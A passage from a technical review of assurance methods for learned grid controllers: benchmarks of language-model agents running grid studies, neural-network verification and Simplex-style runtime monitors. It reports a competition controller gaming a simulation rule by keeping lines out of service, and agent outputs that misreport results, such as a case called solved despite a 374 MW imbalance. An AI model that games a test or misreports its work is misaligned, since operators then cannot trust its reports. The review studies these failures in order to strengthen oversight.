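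They also ran 764 one-week scenarios of their own, switching off one part of the controller at a time. The full controller completed 706, compared with 152 when no action was taken. Without the optimiser, the controller completed 631. The optimiser by itself completed only 70, mostly because it proposed infeasible generator changes. Its proposals became useful once the controller simulated them before acting.

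The clearest benefit of learning is speed. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the grid would be after each action, and used its predictions to shortlist actions. On a 36-substation grid with 66,978 possible actions, simulating every candidate action one step ahead earned the highest reward. The method with the learned shortlist earned 94.6% of that reward in about one two-hundredth of the time, while PPO alone earned 76%.

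Learned agents can also owe their skill to simulations run by another program. Fabrizio and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate an expert program that simulates actions. Without those demonstrations, the agent survived 1,985 steps on their validation episodes, compared with 5,667 for a version that had the demonstrations but lacked another training aid.

A controller that simulates its actions has an advantage for assurance, because each action comes with a prediction that engineers can later check against the outcome. But the evidence for such a controller makes it look better than it is, because its simulations use the same equations and protection rules as the simulator that scores it. A real grid would not match the controller's model so closely.

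### Language-model agents that run grid studies

A language-model agent for grid studies normally uses a separate tool, such as an OPF solver, to calculate power flows. It reads a request, chooses a tool, runs it, interprets the output and decides what to do next. Even if the solver works correctly, the agent can run the wrong study or misreport the result.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an early prototype that shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved the optimal power flow for the 118-bus grid from the running example, all with a 100% success rate. When they had to find the five most critical lines under the N-1 rule, five of the models gave the same lines and a worst overload of 137%, but GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different set and a worst overload of 165%.

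Either five models missed the worst overload on the grid, or the one that reported 165% was wrong despite having the same solver as the others. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task and attribute the difference to the models' architecture and training. A conventional program could have checked the 165% figure by simulating the loss of each of the 186 lines and transformers in turn.

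In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) computed the right answers in advance. Their grid has 39 buses and a total of 46 lines and transformers, so there are 1,035 ways to lose two of the 46 at once. The agent had to report the 20 worst pairs but could run an exact check on only 80, and it got credit only for pairs it had both checked and reported. The test covered eight versions of the grid with different loads and generation.

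| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages reported with evidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed script: check the pairs that carry the most power now | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than a simple script, even though it had access to the script's ranking as a tool. It could have scored 52% by checking the first 80 pairs in that ranking. It did better at finding severe individual cases. On average, the worst outage it checked was 96% as severe as the true worst.

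The weaker models often failed at the procedure. Mistral-Nemo stopped after checking an average of 28 cases, with most of its budget unused. Command-R found 13% of the worst outages but submitted a report for only one of the eight grids. The agents could also adjust generators in advance to make the outages less harmful, but none of the language models tried. A script that made these adjustments reduced the violations by 7.7%.

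Agents have done better on studies of how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. One task in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) was to choose the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them, and test possible remedies. Each model tried ten times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded every time, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 nine times each, Haiku 4.5 seven times, and a small Qwen model never. The failed Haiku and Qwen runs mostly broke down while the models were operating the simulation software, before their engineering judgement mattered.

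Completed runs still contained numerical errors. In one of the short circuits, the voltage at the worst-affected bus fell to 0.655 of its nominal value. All five models that completed the task reported higher values, between 0.679 and 0.72, and so understated the fault's severity.

The other task was to repair a computer model of a solar plant. The model had failed all eight of its quality tests, and the agent could change only four control settings. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs and Haiku 4.5 in nine, but they typically arrived at different settings. Grid operators use such models to predict what the real plant will do, so a model that passes the tests with the wrong settings could be more misleading than one that visibly fails. An engineer would therefore still have to compare the settings with those at the plant.

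The newest language models are much stronger. *TuneBench* (Pomarico, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two employees of the Italian transmission operator Terna, tested whether agents could adjust models of a generator and a battery until their simulated responses matched a target. Engineers do this when a manufacturer will not disclose its model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 reproduced every target almost exactly within 15 simulations, while a genetic algorithm, a conventional search method, did worse with 150. Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Haiku 4.5 all failed on at least part of the benchmark. GPT-5.5's 30% score on double outages is therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform.

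*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests agents on 41 kinds of task, from relay settings to forecasting. The best agents scored close to the maximum. Weaker ones made serious physical errors, including a fault current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the charge limits. In *PowerBench* (2026), several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled when the answer depended on several devices. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed.

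### What language models change for assurance

Unlike the set-point network, a language-model agent may answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct. In the generator voltage test in *TuneBench*, some Sonnet 5 runs found the exact solution and others did not. Testers therefore have to repeat each task, and even ten runs may not be enough, because an agent that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten.

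Wrong results are also harder to notice when they are well written. Jin and colleagues print a log in which the agent's output describes the 118-bus case as solved, with no violations of voltage or line limits. Further down, the output lists 3,868 MW of generation for 4,242 MW of load. The system's design required a power mismatch below 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on the usual scale, yet this solution scored 7.2 out of 10 on the system's own validator.

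The agent did point out the 374 MW gap and suggest possible causes. The total most likely left out the balancing generator, since the log lists 53 generators and the test case has 54. The solution may well have been correct and only the summary wrong, but an operator reading the first few lines would have had no way to know that.

Developers can reduce invented numbers by making the agent take every figure from a tool's output. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which assesses new grid connections, also checks the agent's reply against the tool results before releasing it. It passed 49 of 56 test scenarios in its latest run. These safeguards do not ensure that the agent ran the right study. Trashchenkov's scoring ignores the agent's explanation and recalculates the physics from the agent's answer, which is a good method for acceptance tests too.

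A utility owns the weights of its set-point network and decides when to retrain it, but the outside supplier of a hosted language model can update or withdraw the model without the utility's involvement. Zhang and colleagues list such updates among the reasons repeated runs can differ. A utility can ask for a fixed version and repeat its acceptance tests whenever the version changes. It can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which gives it control over updates but may reduce accuracy. In Trashchenkov's tests, the very large open model Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.93 out of 1, close to the leading agents' 0.95 to 0.97, while a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, averaged 0.66.

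A language model needs to be tested together with the software around it, because that software affects the result. This software, often called a harness, supplies the instructions and tools and runs the loop of actions. In Trashchenkov's tests, GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 in one harness and 0.44 in another on the same tasks. These were single runs, so the exact gap is uncertain, but all four models tested in both harnesses did worse in the second. The utility should therefore approve a particular combination of model, harness, instructions and tools, and treat a change to any of them as a new version.

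### What simulator scores leave out

Many benchmarks simplify the physics. The double-outage test uses a linear approximation that ignores voltage and reactive power, so an agent could get a perfect score while missing every voltage problem. Mylonas and colleagues warn against treating the test as a replacement for a full security analysis. Grid2Op can solve the full AC equations, but only once per five-minute step, so it does not simulate the swings in frequency and voltage in the seconds after a fault, when protection relays act.

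A controller can also depend on information prepared in advance about a particular grid, but a real utility adds lines and substations every year. The rollout controller has a library of 907 arrangements for 40 substations, and another record of 246 arrangements of a single substation for the outage of one particular line. Dogoulis and Cordy report a similar limitation in an agent adapted from the 2023 winner. Using it on another grid would mean rebuilding its whole set of actions, which would take a great deal of computation.

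Benchmark data are usually cleaner than a utility's. In *TuneBench*, a simulator produced the target responses using the same type of model that the agents adjusted, so an exact match was possible. Measurements from a real plant contain noise, and the manufacturer's controller may differ in structure from any standard model. Pomarico and colleagues leave finding that structure to future work.

Controllers can score well by exploiting a rule of the simulation. In the 2026 competition, the opponent could not attack a region if one of its attackable lines was already out of service. The rollout controller kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the load on the grid was low enough. Across the 764 local scenarios, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62. On a real grid, the tactic would give up spare lines to deter attackers who are not bound by that rule. Krame Kadurha and colleagues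 disclosed the tactic and tested the controller without it. The controller still completed 679 scenarios, compared with 706 with the tactic, so most of its success did not depend on the exploit, which the competition result alone could not have shown.

Their paper also describes software faults of the kind that hardware-in-the-loop testing looks for. On the competition platform, the controller kept using power-flow factors for the grid's initial layout after the layout had changed, though it had updated them correctly in local tests. When renewable output was high, it also sent storage units a request apparently meant to charge them, but with the sign that Grid2Op executes as discharging. The controller finished among the top five despite these faults, so a high score did not mean that the software worked as intended.

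Reusing the same test cases can also inflate a score. The team used 33 evaluations on one set of 208 scenarios to decide which features to keep, and scored 72.93 on that set. It scored 64.39 on the final, unseen set, although it completed five more weeks. The team has not isolated the cause, and the final set may have been harder.

Average survival time hides rare, severe failures. An agent that blacks out the grid on the 27th day of a 28-day episode still survives for about 96% of it. The best AlphaZero-style agent survived for 98.4% of an episode on average. If its failures came halfway through an episode on average, about one episode in 32 ended in a blackout, or one blackout every two and a half years. Testers should report the number and size of blackouts, which would matter far more on a real grid than average survival time.

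The scoring program can be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents had to locate a fault from indicator readings. All three named the correct section of line, but the program marked them wrong because it had incorrectly calculated which indicators would detect the fault. Its built-in checks missed the error because the reference answers came from the same code. Trashchenkov now treats a failure by every agent as a reason to inspect the test.

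### Trials by grid operators

Results from live grids are much scarcer than benchmark scores. The GridOptions tool from the Dutch-German transmission operator TenneT suggests substation changes to relieve congestion expected the next day. Growth in wind and solar power is already stretching the grid and its control-room staff, according to TenneT's paper, *GridOptions tool real world day ahead congestion management using topological remedial actions*. GridOptions is among the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. The tool only gives advice, and operators cannot give it feedback through the same channel. Planning a day ahead leaves time to check each suggestion with ordinary power-flow software.

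Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, has given its software more authority. Its tool decides how much control energy the grid needs, then automatically selects and activates the cheapest offers. Control energy is power that the operator buys at short notice to keep supply and demand equal. Swissgrid (2026) says that the tool followed a successful pilot and that operators regularly check the results. Choosing the cheapest offers is a conventional optimisation problem, so any learned component probably predicts the need. The tool is still an important precedent for the set-point network, because it acts on the balance of a national grid without a person approving each step.

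Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) reviewed software that optimises the layout of a transmission network. It found promising trials, but none had gone beyond test environments or limited support in control rooms. No product could automatically and accurately handle overloads, voltage and stability together across many scenarios. A few transmission operators had begun to introduce machine learning.

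NESO found that linear power-flow calculations were sufficient for relieving overloads, while full AC methods were still too slow for use within the day. It also found the user interfaces too basic for control rooms. The network models in operators' office systems and control systems did not match, so a tool could give different answers depending on which model it used. A utility planning a shadow trial would have to fix that mismatch first to tell whether a disagreement came from the tool or the data.

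## Proving limits on a neural network's outputs

Each test case checks a single set of loads, but the set-point network has 99 loads that can each take any value from 60% to 100% of nominal. Formal verification covers all of those values at once by proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range. Such a proof is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula.

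Let f(x) be the network's power target for one generator when the loads are x, let X be the permitted range of loads, and let Pmax be the generator's maximum. Engineers can ask a yes-or-no question, whether f(x) ≤ Pmax for every x in X. They can also ask for the worst-case violation, the largest amount by which the output can break the limit anywhere in the range:

ν = max over x in X of max(f(x) − Pmax, 0)

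If ν is zero, the limit always holds. If it isn't, its size matters, because an excess of 0.1 MW and one of 100 MW require different responses. Testing gives a lower bound on ν, since the worst case in a sample is never worse than the worst case overall. Most verification methods give an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two.

### A network with two neurons

Most of the networks that researchers verify use ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Take a tiny network with one input x, a town's demand relative to its usual value, which ranges from −10 to +10 MW. It has two neurons,

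A = max(0, x)
B = max(0, x − 4)

and its target for a nearby generator, in megawatts, is

y = 190 + A − B

The generator covers the first 4 MW of extra demand and other generators supply the rest, so y never exceeds 194 MW. If the generator's maximum is 195 MW, y always stays within it. A person can see this immediately, but a program needs a method that also works for networks with hundreds of neurons.

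The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. A lies between 0 and 10, and B between 0 and 6, so y is at most 190 + 10 − 0 = 200. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays within a limit of 195. It combines the highest value of A, which requires x = 10, with the lowest value of B, which requires x to be 4 or less.

Linear relaxation avoids some of this by replacing each neuron with straight lines that enclose it, which keeps the connection to x. Over this range A never rises above the line (x + 10)/2. Because the formula subtracts B, a ceiling on y needs a floor under B, and B is at least s(x − 4) for any slope s from 0 to 1. Therefore

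y ≤ 190 + (x + 10)/2 − s(x − 4)

With a slope of 0 the ceiling is 200 again, and with a slope of 1 it is 204. A slope of ½ cancels the x terms and lowers the ceiling to 197, which is still too high.

Splitting the input range at zero completes the proof, because the limit holds in both halves. From −10 to 0, both neurons output zero and y is 190. From 0 to 10, A equals x and B is at least x − 4 (the lower bound with slope 1), so y ≤ 190 + x − (x − 4) = 194.

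A verifier repeats this cycle of bounding and splitting until it proves the limit everywhere, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time. Splitting every input soon becomes impossible, since halving the range of each of 198 inputs once makes about 4 × 10⁵⁹ pieces. Verifiers therefore often split on neurons instead, checking separately the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off.

### The exact method and its cost

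Mixed-integer linear programming finds the worst case exactly. It optimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron that could be either on or off gets a switch b, which is 0 or 1. For neuron B, where x − 4 lies between −14 and 6, the conditions are

B ≥ 0
B ≥ x − 4
B ≤ 6b
B ≤ x − 4 + 14(1 − b)

These constraints force B to be 0 if b is 0, and to equal x − 4 if b is 1. A solver then maximises y and returns the worst case and the input that causes it.

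The proof is difficult because each added neuron doubles the number of on-off combinations, from four for two neurons to about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ for the set-point network's 150 hidden neurons. A solver can discard whole groups of combinations that its bounds rule out, but it has to search far more of them when the bounds are loose.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this method to power systems. They verified classifiers, networks that label a grid state safe or unsafe, and measured how much easier the proof became when most of a network's weights were zero. On a 162-bus grid, the solver found no answer within 50 minutes for a network with four layers of 100 neurons. After they retrained the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the solver needed 22 seconds, with no loss of accuracy on test data.

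They also found that a range of inputs can include physically impossible states. In one test, they asked how far generation could rise from zero before the classifier called any state safe. The correct answer was 66.2% of the range. The proof gave 59.4% when it allowed states in which supply and demand could not balance, and 65.2% when it excluded them.

### CROWN and its extensions

CROWN is a much faster method based on linear relaxation. It works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's neurons with straight lines, until a single linear expression in the inputs bounds the output. The maximum of this expression is easy to calculate, because each input takes its highest or lowest value depending on the sign of its coefficient. CROWN sets the slopes of the lines by a fixed rule, so its bounds can be as loose as the 200 in the example.

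α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them step by step, which is how a program would find the slope of ½. If the result is still inconclusive, β-CROWN splits neurons into on and off cases and makes each bound take account of its case. Suppose B is off, so that x is at most 4. The bound is then 190 + (x + 10)/2, which still reaches 200 at x = 10, a value that this case excludes. β-CROWN adds the term β(4 − x), with β at least zero. Since 4 − x is never negative in this case, the bound remains valid. With β = ½ it falls to 197, and splitting A as well brings it down to 194.

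The combined program, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). It placed first among seven tools in the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). They note that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds, splitting and graphics processors.

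Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, adapted the program to grids. A grid has hundreds of limits, and checking each one separately is slow. They used the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

to add extra ReLU layers that pick out the smallest safety margin, so that one proof covers every limit. Their network had 1,000 neurons and proposed generator outputs for a 300-bus grid, using the linear DC version of OPF. With each load free to vary by 25% either way, α,β-CROWN found a violation of the normal generator limits in about six seconds. When they raised the limits by 20%, it proved in 18 seconds that no violation was possible, while Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, had not finished after an hour.

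### Small input changes that flip a classification

An adversarial example is an input that a network gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the network gets right. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found several for a classifier that judged whether a 14-bus grid met the N-1 rule and was stable after small disturbances. The classifier was 99.8% accurate on 1,500 test cases, but only 15 of those cases were safe, so labelling every case unsafe would have been 99.0% accurate. The classifier mislabelled three of the 15 safe cases as unsafe.

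The classifier changed its answer for one safe state from "safe" to "unsafe" when the output of each of four generators was lowered by 0.5% of its range. A conventional calculation showed that the altered state was still safe. This second check is necessary because a small change near the true safety boundary can make a grid unsafe, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

A false alarm like this one costs money, since operators may change generators' output unnecessarily. Labelling an unsafe state as safe is worse. On a harder 162-bus problem with uncertain wind and demand, another of their classifiers labelled 609 of 13,944 unsafe test cases (about 4%) as safe.

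Adversarial examples are also useful for training. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them, correctly labeled, to the training data for a 9-bus grid. The neural network's error rate on separate test cases fell from 2.2% to 0.5%.

Meter errors and wrong forecasts can slightly change a neural network's inputs without any attacker. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, also consider false data that an attacker keeps close to the true values. Their network predicts whether generators will stay in step after a fault, and another program uses the predictions to choose generator outputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks that the predicted stability stays above a threshold for every load and renewable output within the expected error. If the check fails, the method increases the safety margin and calculates new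 generator outputs. On a 500-bus grid this raised costs only slightly. The proof covers only the network's prediction, so a network that wrongly predicts stability over the whole range would still pass.

### Training a network to have a smaller worst case

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest results for AC-OPF. It compares two designs, each with three hidden layers, on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. The set-point design takes the loads and predicts the generators' power and voltage targets. A conventional power-flow solver then calculates the other voltages and the line flows. The voltage design predicts the real and imaginary parts of the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas give the flows and generator outputs.

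For each grid they generated 55,000 sets of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, and kept 5,000 of them for testing. They trained each design once in the ordinary way and once with an added penalty for its worst case:

L = L₀ + Λ Σ_c (1/N_c) Σ_n ν_c,n

L₀ is the ordinary training score, which already penalises violations in the training cases. ν_c,n is CROWN's upper bound on the violation of limit n in class c (such as line flows), N_c is the number of limits in that class, and Λ sets how strongly training penalises these bounds. The bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can reduce them directly.

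The penalised networks were fast and fairly close to the solver's cost:

| Grid | Design | Neurons per layer | Speed-up over the AC-OPF solver | Cost score | Average match with individual loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | Set-point | 75 | 40× | 97.3% | 100% |
| 57 buses | Voltage | 100 | 6,780× | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 118 buses | Set-point | 75 | 51× | 96.9% | 100% |
| 118 buses | Voltage | 100 | 10,754× | 98.8% | 98.4% |
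| 300 buses | Set-point | 100 | 130× | 99.8% | 100% |
| 300 buses | Voltage | 150 | 40,347× | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 793 buses | Set-point | 100 | 140× | 98.9% | 100% |
| 793 buses | Voltage | 250 | 60,397× | 98.8% | 84.9% |

The set-point design is slower because it still has to run the power-flow solver, but that solver makes supply match demand at every bus. In the voltage design, the predicted voltages imply loads that differ from the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty raised the average mismatch at a load from 10.5% to about 15%. The penalty added almost nothing to the training time of the set-point design. It added between 12% and 42% for the voltage design, and the largest network took 28 hours to train.

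α,β-CROWN answers yes-or-no questions, so Giraud and colleagues found each worst case by repeated halving. If the program proved that a violation could never exceed 10, they asked about 5, and so on. When a question ran out of time, they kept the last proved value. The results are therefore ceilings, and some are far above the true worst case. The table compares them with the largest violations that the penalised networks produced in the 5,000 test cases, all in per unit, the standard relative scale for grid quantities.

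| Grid | Design | Generator power: largest in tests | Proved ceiling, ordinary training | Proved ceiling, with penalty | Generator voltage: ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | Set-point | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 0.02 |
| 57 buses | Voltage | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | Set-point | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
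| 118 buses | Voltage | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | Set-point | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 | 2.33 | 0.10 |
| 300 buses | Voltage | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | Set-point | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 | 2.83 | 0.09 |
| 793 buses | Voltage | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

For power, one unit is usually 100 MW. The ceiling of 3,820 would then be 382,000 MW on a grid with a nominal demand of 13,218 MW, so it reflects a failed proof more than a real danger. For the set-point design, the penalty cut the ceilings on generator power by 45% to 89%. Giraud and colleagues report a reduction of 55% or more, but on the 57-bus and 300-bus grids the ceilings were still about 55% of their size without the penalty.

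A lower ceiling doesn't always mean a safer network. On the 118-bus grid, the penalty cut the voltage design's ceiling on generator power violations from 70.98 to 2.32, but the largest violation found in tests rose from 1.21 to 1.48. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the network easier to verify. This is still useful, because engineers now know that the worst violation is between 1.48 and 2.32, while without the penalty it could be anywhere from 1.21 to 70.98.

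The voltage design also allows proofs about line flows and reactive power:

| Grid | Line flow: largest in tests | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, with penalty | Generator reactive power: largest in tests | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 10.96 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 63.06 | 3.90 |
| 118 buses | 0.04 | 8.25 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 69.34 | 2.53 |
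| 300 buses | 0.36 | 5.28 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 314.31 | 9.22 |
| 793 buses | 0.08 | 38.33 | 2.12 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |

The strongest result is for line flows on the 57-bus grid, where no permitted combination of loads makes the network predict an overloaded line. But the proof concerns the predicted state, which does not match the real loads exactly, so the real flows would differ somewhat if a utility applied the corresponding generator settings. The difference can be large on lines with very low reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

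The penalty uses an average, so training can reduce it while leaving a few large violations. In the penalised voltage network for the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had worst-case violations under 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's reached 10.83%. The proofs also allow every load to vary independently, although loads rose and fell together in the training data. A ceiling may therefore come from a combination of loads that would never occur on the grid.

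### How large a violation of 0.1 per unit is

For voltage, one unit is the nominal voltage of the bus, so 0.1 is 10% of nominal, or 13.8 kV on a 138 kV bus. A violation is the amount by which the voltage falls outside the permitted range. If the range is 0.94 to 1.06, a violation of 0.1 means a voltage of 0.84 or 1.16.

At 1.16, the voltage exceeds nominal by more than two and a half times the allowed amount, which strains insulation and may trip overvoltage relays. At 0.84, equipment that needs constant power draws about 19% more current, which heats the lines and lowers the voltage further. The set-point design's ceilings of 0.09 and 0.10 on the two largest grids are therefore too high to accept as they stand, and the voltage design's ceilings of 0.35 to 0.38 on the three largest grids are much worse.

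Generator targets are easy to correct. Giraud and colleagues point out that a few lines of ordinary code can replace any target outside the generator's limits with the nearest limit. This doesn't work for line flows or for the voltages at buses without generators, because the physics of the whole grid determines them.

### What engineers can prove about the set-point network

The network in the running example has the set-point design and the same permitted loads that Giraud and colleagues used. Their 118-bus network is slightly larger, with 75 neurons per layer instead of 50, but their results give a good idea of what to expect from the example. They proved that their network's voltage targets always stay within their limits and that no power target exceeds its limit by more than about 114 MW.

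Clamping the power targets in ordinary code would remove that violation without any proof, but the proof is still useful because it puts an upper bound on how much the clamp might have to change a target. If the clamp cut one generator's target by 114 MW, the balancing generator would have to supply the difference, and in the earlier example a shortfall of 22 MW was enough to overload it.

The method cannot prove anything about this network's line flows. Bound propagation needs a fixed sequence of operations from input to output, and the power-flow solver doesn't have one because it repeats its calculation until the answer stops changing. The proof doesn't cover the balancing generator's actual output either, since that also comes from the solver. In the 5,000 tests on the 118-bus grid, the largest line violation was 0.13 per unit. On the 300-bus grid, training with the penalty raised the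 largest violation from 1.20 to 1.77, presumably because the penalty covered only the generators' limits.

The developers could switch to the voltage design and accept its mismatch with the loads, or keep the set-point design and calculate line flows with the linear DC approximation, a fixed formula. A proof would then cover only the approximate flows, so they would need a margin for the approximation error. Including the full AC equations in an exact proof is much harder. Chevalier and colleagues report that an earlier attempt took up to five hours on small grids. Giraud and colleagues plan to develop guaranteed bounds on the power-flow solution itself, which would fill this gap. Until then, the utility has to check the line flows of each proposal during operation.

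### What a proof leaves open

A proof for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal does not apply at 101%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest using a neural network only where its guarantees hold, which a simple range check can enforce. That check cannot detect a false reading inside the range. If a meter reads 50 MW too low, the proof applies to the reported loads, not the actual loads on the grid. Su and Zhao address this by verifying a band around each reading, which covers errors up to the width of the band but not a larger falsification.

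Proofs about line flows also apply to only one grid layout, because the formulas contain the constants of every line in service. A proof therefore stops applying when a line goes out. This is a serious gap because the N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component. Chevalier and colleagues included the rule in the verification problem, but tested this only on a 4-bus grid with a four-neuron network. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) addresses worst-case proofs for neural networks that model line switching. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) instead applies interval bounds to the linear version of the conventional calculation with contingencies.

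Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, calculate voltages after a line outage using a network trained only on the intact 118-bus grid. The network calculates voltages from loads and generator settings. Losing a line affects the rest of the grid in the same way as changing the power injected at the line's two ends. The size of that change depends on the voltages, so the method starts with guessed voltages, calculates the change, runs the network and repeats with the new voltages. They derived a condition under which this process is guaranteed to converge, and proved that it held for all but three of 177 single-line outages. In practice, the process converged for those three as well.

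The method can settle on an incorrect answer, and its errors grew noticeably for some of the most difficult outages. It took 0.22 milliseconds per case on a graphics processor, compared with 0.26 for a conventional method on an ordinary processor. A utility with a grid this small would gain little from replacing an established calculation with one that is harder to assure.

Errors in the grid model carry over into the proof. If the database gives a line a limit of 500 MW and the real limit is 450 MW, a correct proof can allow a flow of 490 MW. Engineers can prove a stricter limit to leave a margin, or treat uncertain line constants as extra inputs with their own ranges, which loosens the bounds. Both methods require a rough estimate of how wrong the data could be.

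A proof also covers only the properties someone specified. A network that always proposed the same modest output for every generator would satisfy every generator limit but be useless. The competition's power-grid benchmark, ml4acopf, checks power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits. These checks would not detect a network whose proposed output for a generator jumps by 40 MW every five minutes. Giraud and colleagues intend to extend verification to limits on how fast generators can change their output.

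Finally, verifiers are software and can be wrong. In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues recorded 62 verdicts that were incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and does not guarantee its results, and none came from α,β-CROWN. They also found inputs that broke a limit on one computer but not on another, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. When they allowed for a rounding difference of one millionth, the total rose to 495, with 437 from the sampling tool. A utility should therefore run the verified network on hardware whose rounding it has checked, and prove its limits with a small margin.

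The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong verdict and award 10 for a correct one. The competition also includes problems with known answers. In one set, every problem has a hidden input that breaks the limit, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output each proof in full. An assessor could then check the proof with a separate, much simpler program.

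## Restricting a learned controller while it runs

The proofs about the set-point network do not cover line flows, so the utility has to check the flows each time the network proposes set-points. Engineers call checking a learned component's actions during operation and replacing unsafe ones runtime assurance. A runtime check covers only the current case, but it can include anything a computer can calculate in time, such as a full power flow.

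ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists two such designs among its control measures. One switches to another controller when it detects a problem, and the other uses a supervision function to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller, here the learned one, with a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. The learned controller normally runs the system. A monitor checks the system's state and the learned controller's next action, and switches control to the fallback if that action could lead to a state from which the fallback could not recover.

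The switch has to happen before the limit is reached, because the fallback needs time to take effect. Suppose a line can carry 500 MW, and the learned controller has set generators moving so that its flow rises by 6 MW a minute. The monitor checks once a minute, and the fallback needs another minute to calculate and send new targets, so up to two minutes pass and the flow rises by 12 MW. The generators then respond gradually, reducing the rate of rise by 2 MW a minute every minute. The flow rises by another 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 MW before it stops. The switch therefore has to come at

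L − vd − v²/(2a) = 500 − 12 − 9 = 479 MW

where L is the limit, v the rate of rise, d the delay and a the rate at which the fallback slows the rise. A monitor that waited for 500 MW could let the flow reach 521 MW. If the flow were rising twice as fast, the switch would have to come at 440 MW, so a fixed alarm at 479 MW would be too late.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derived a switching rule of this kind automatically. They used a barrier certificate h(x), a function that is positive only in states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The rule switches to the fallback if

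ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value of h one control step after action u, and λ is the largest possible error in that prediction. The rule also switches if the state is so close to the edge of its permitted range that it could leave within one step. Damare and colleagues proved that a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule, provided that the equations describing it are correct.

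One test of the rule used a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run disconnected from the main one. The inverter's voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, so its upper limit was 0.4944 kV. For the test, a controller that raised the voltage continuously replaced the neural controller. Over 100 runs, the rule switched at an average of 0.4921 kV, about three control steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. A rule that switched much earlier would also have been safe, but it would have used the learned controller less of the time.

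The monitor and its thresholds need evidence of their own. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, proposes using testing to supply the thresholds for a Simplex layer and formal verification to supply the monitors.

### Projecting an action onto the safe set

Switching discards the learned controller's whole proposal, even if only one line is slightly over its limit. Projection instead finds the closest safe action:

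u* = the u in S that minimises ‖u − u₀‖²

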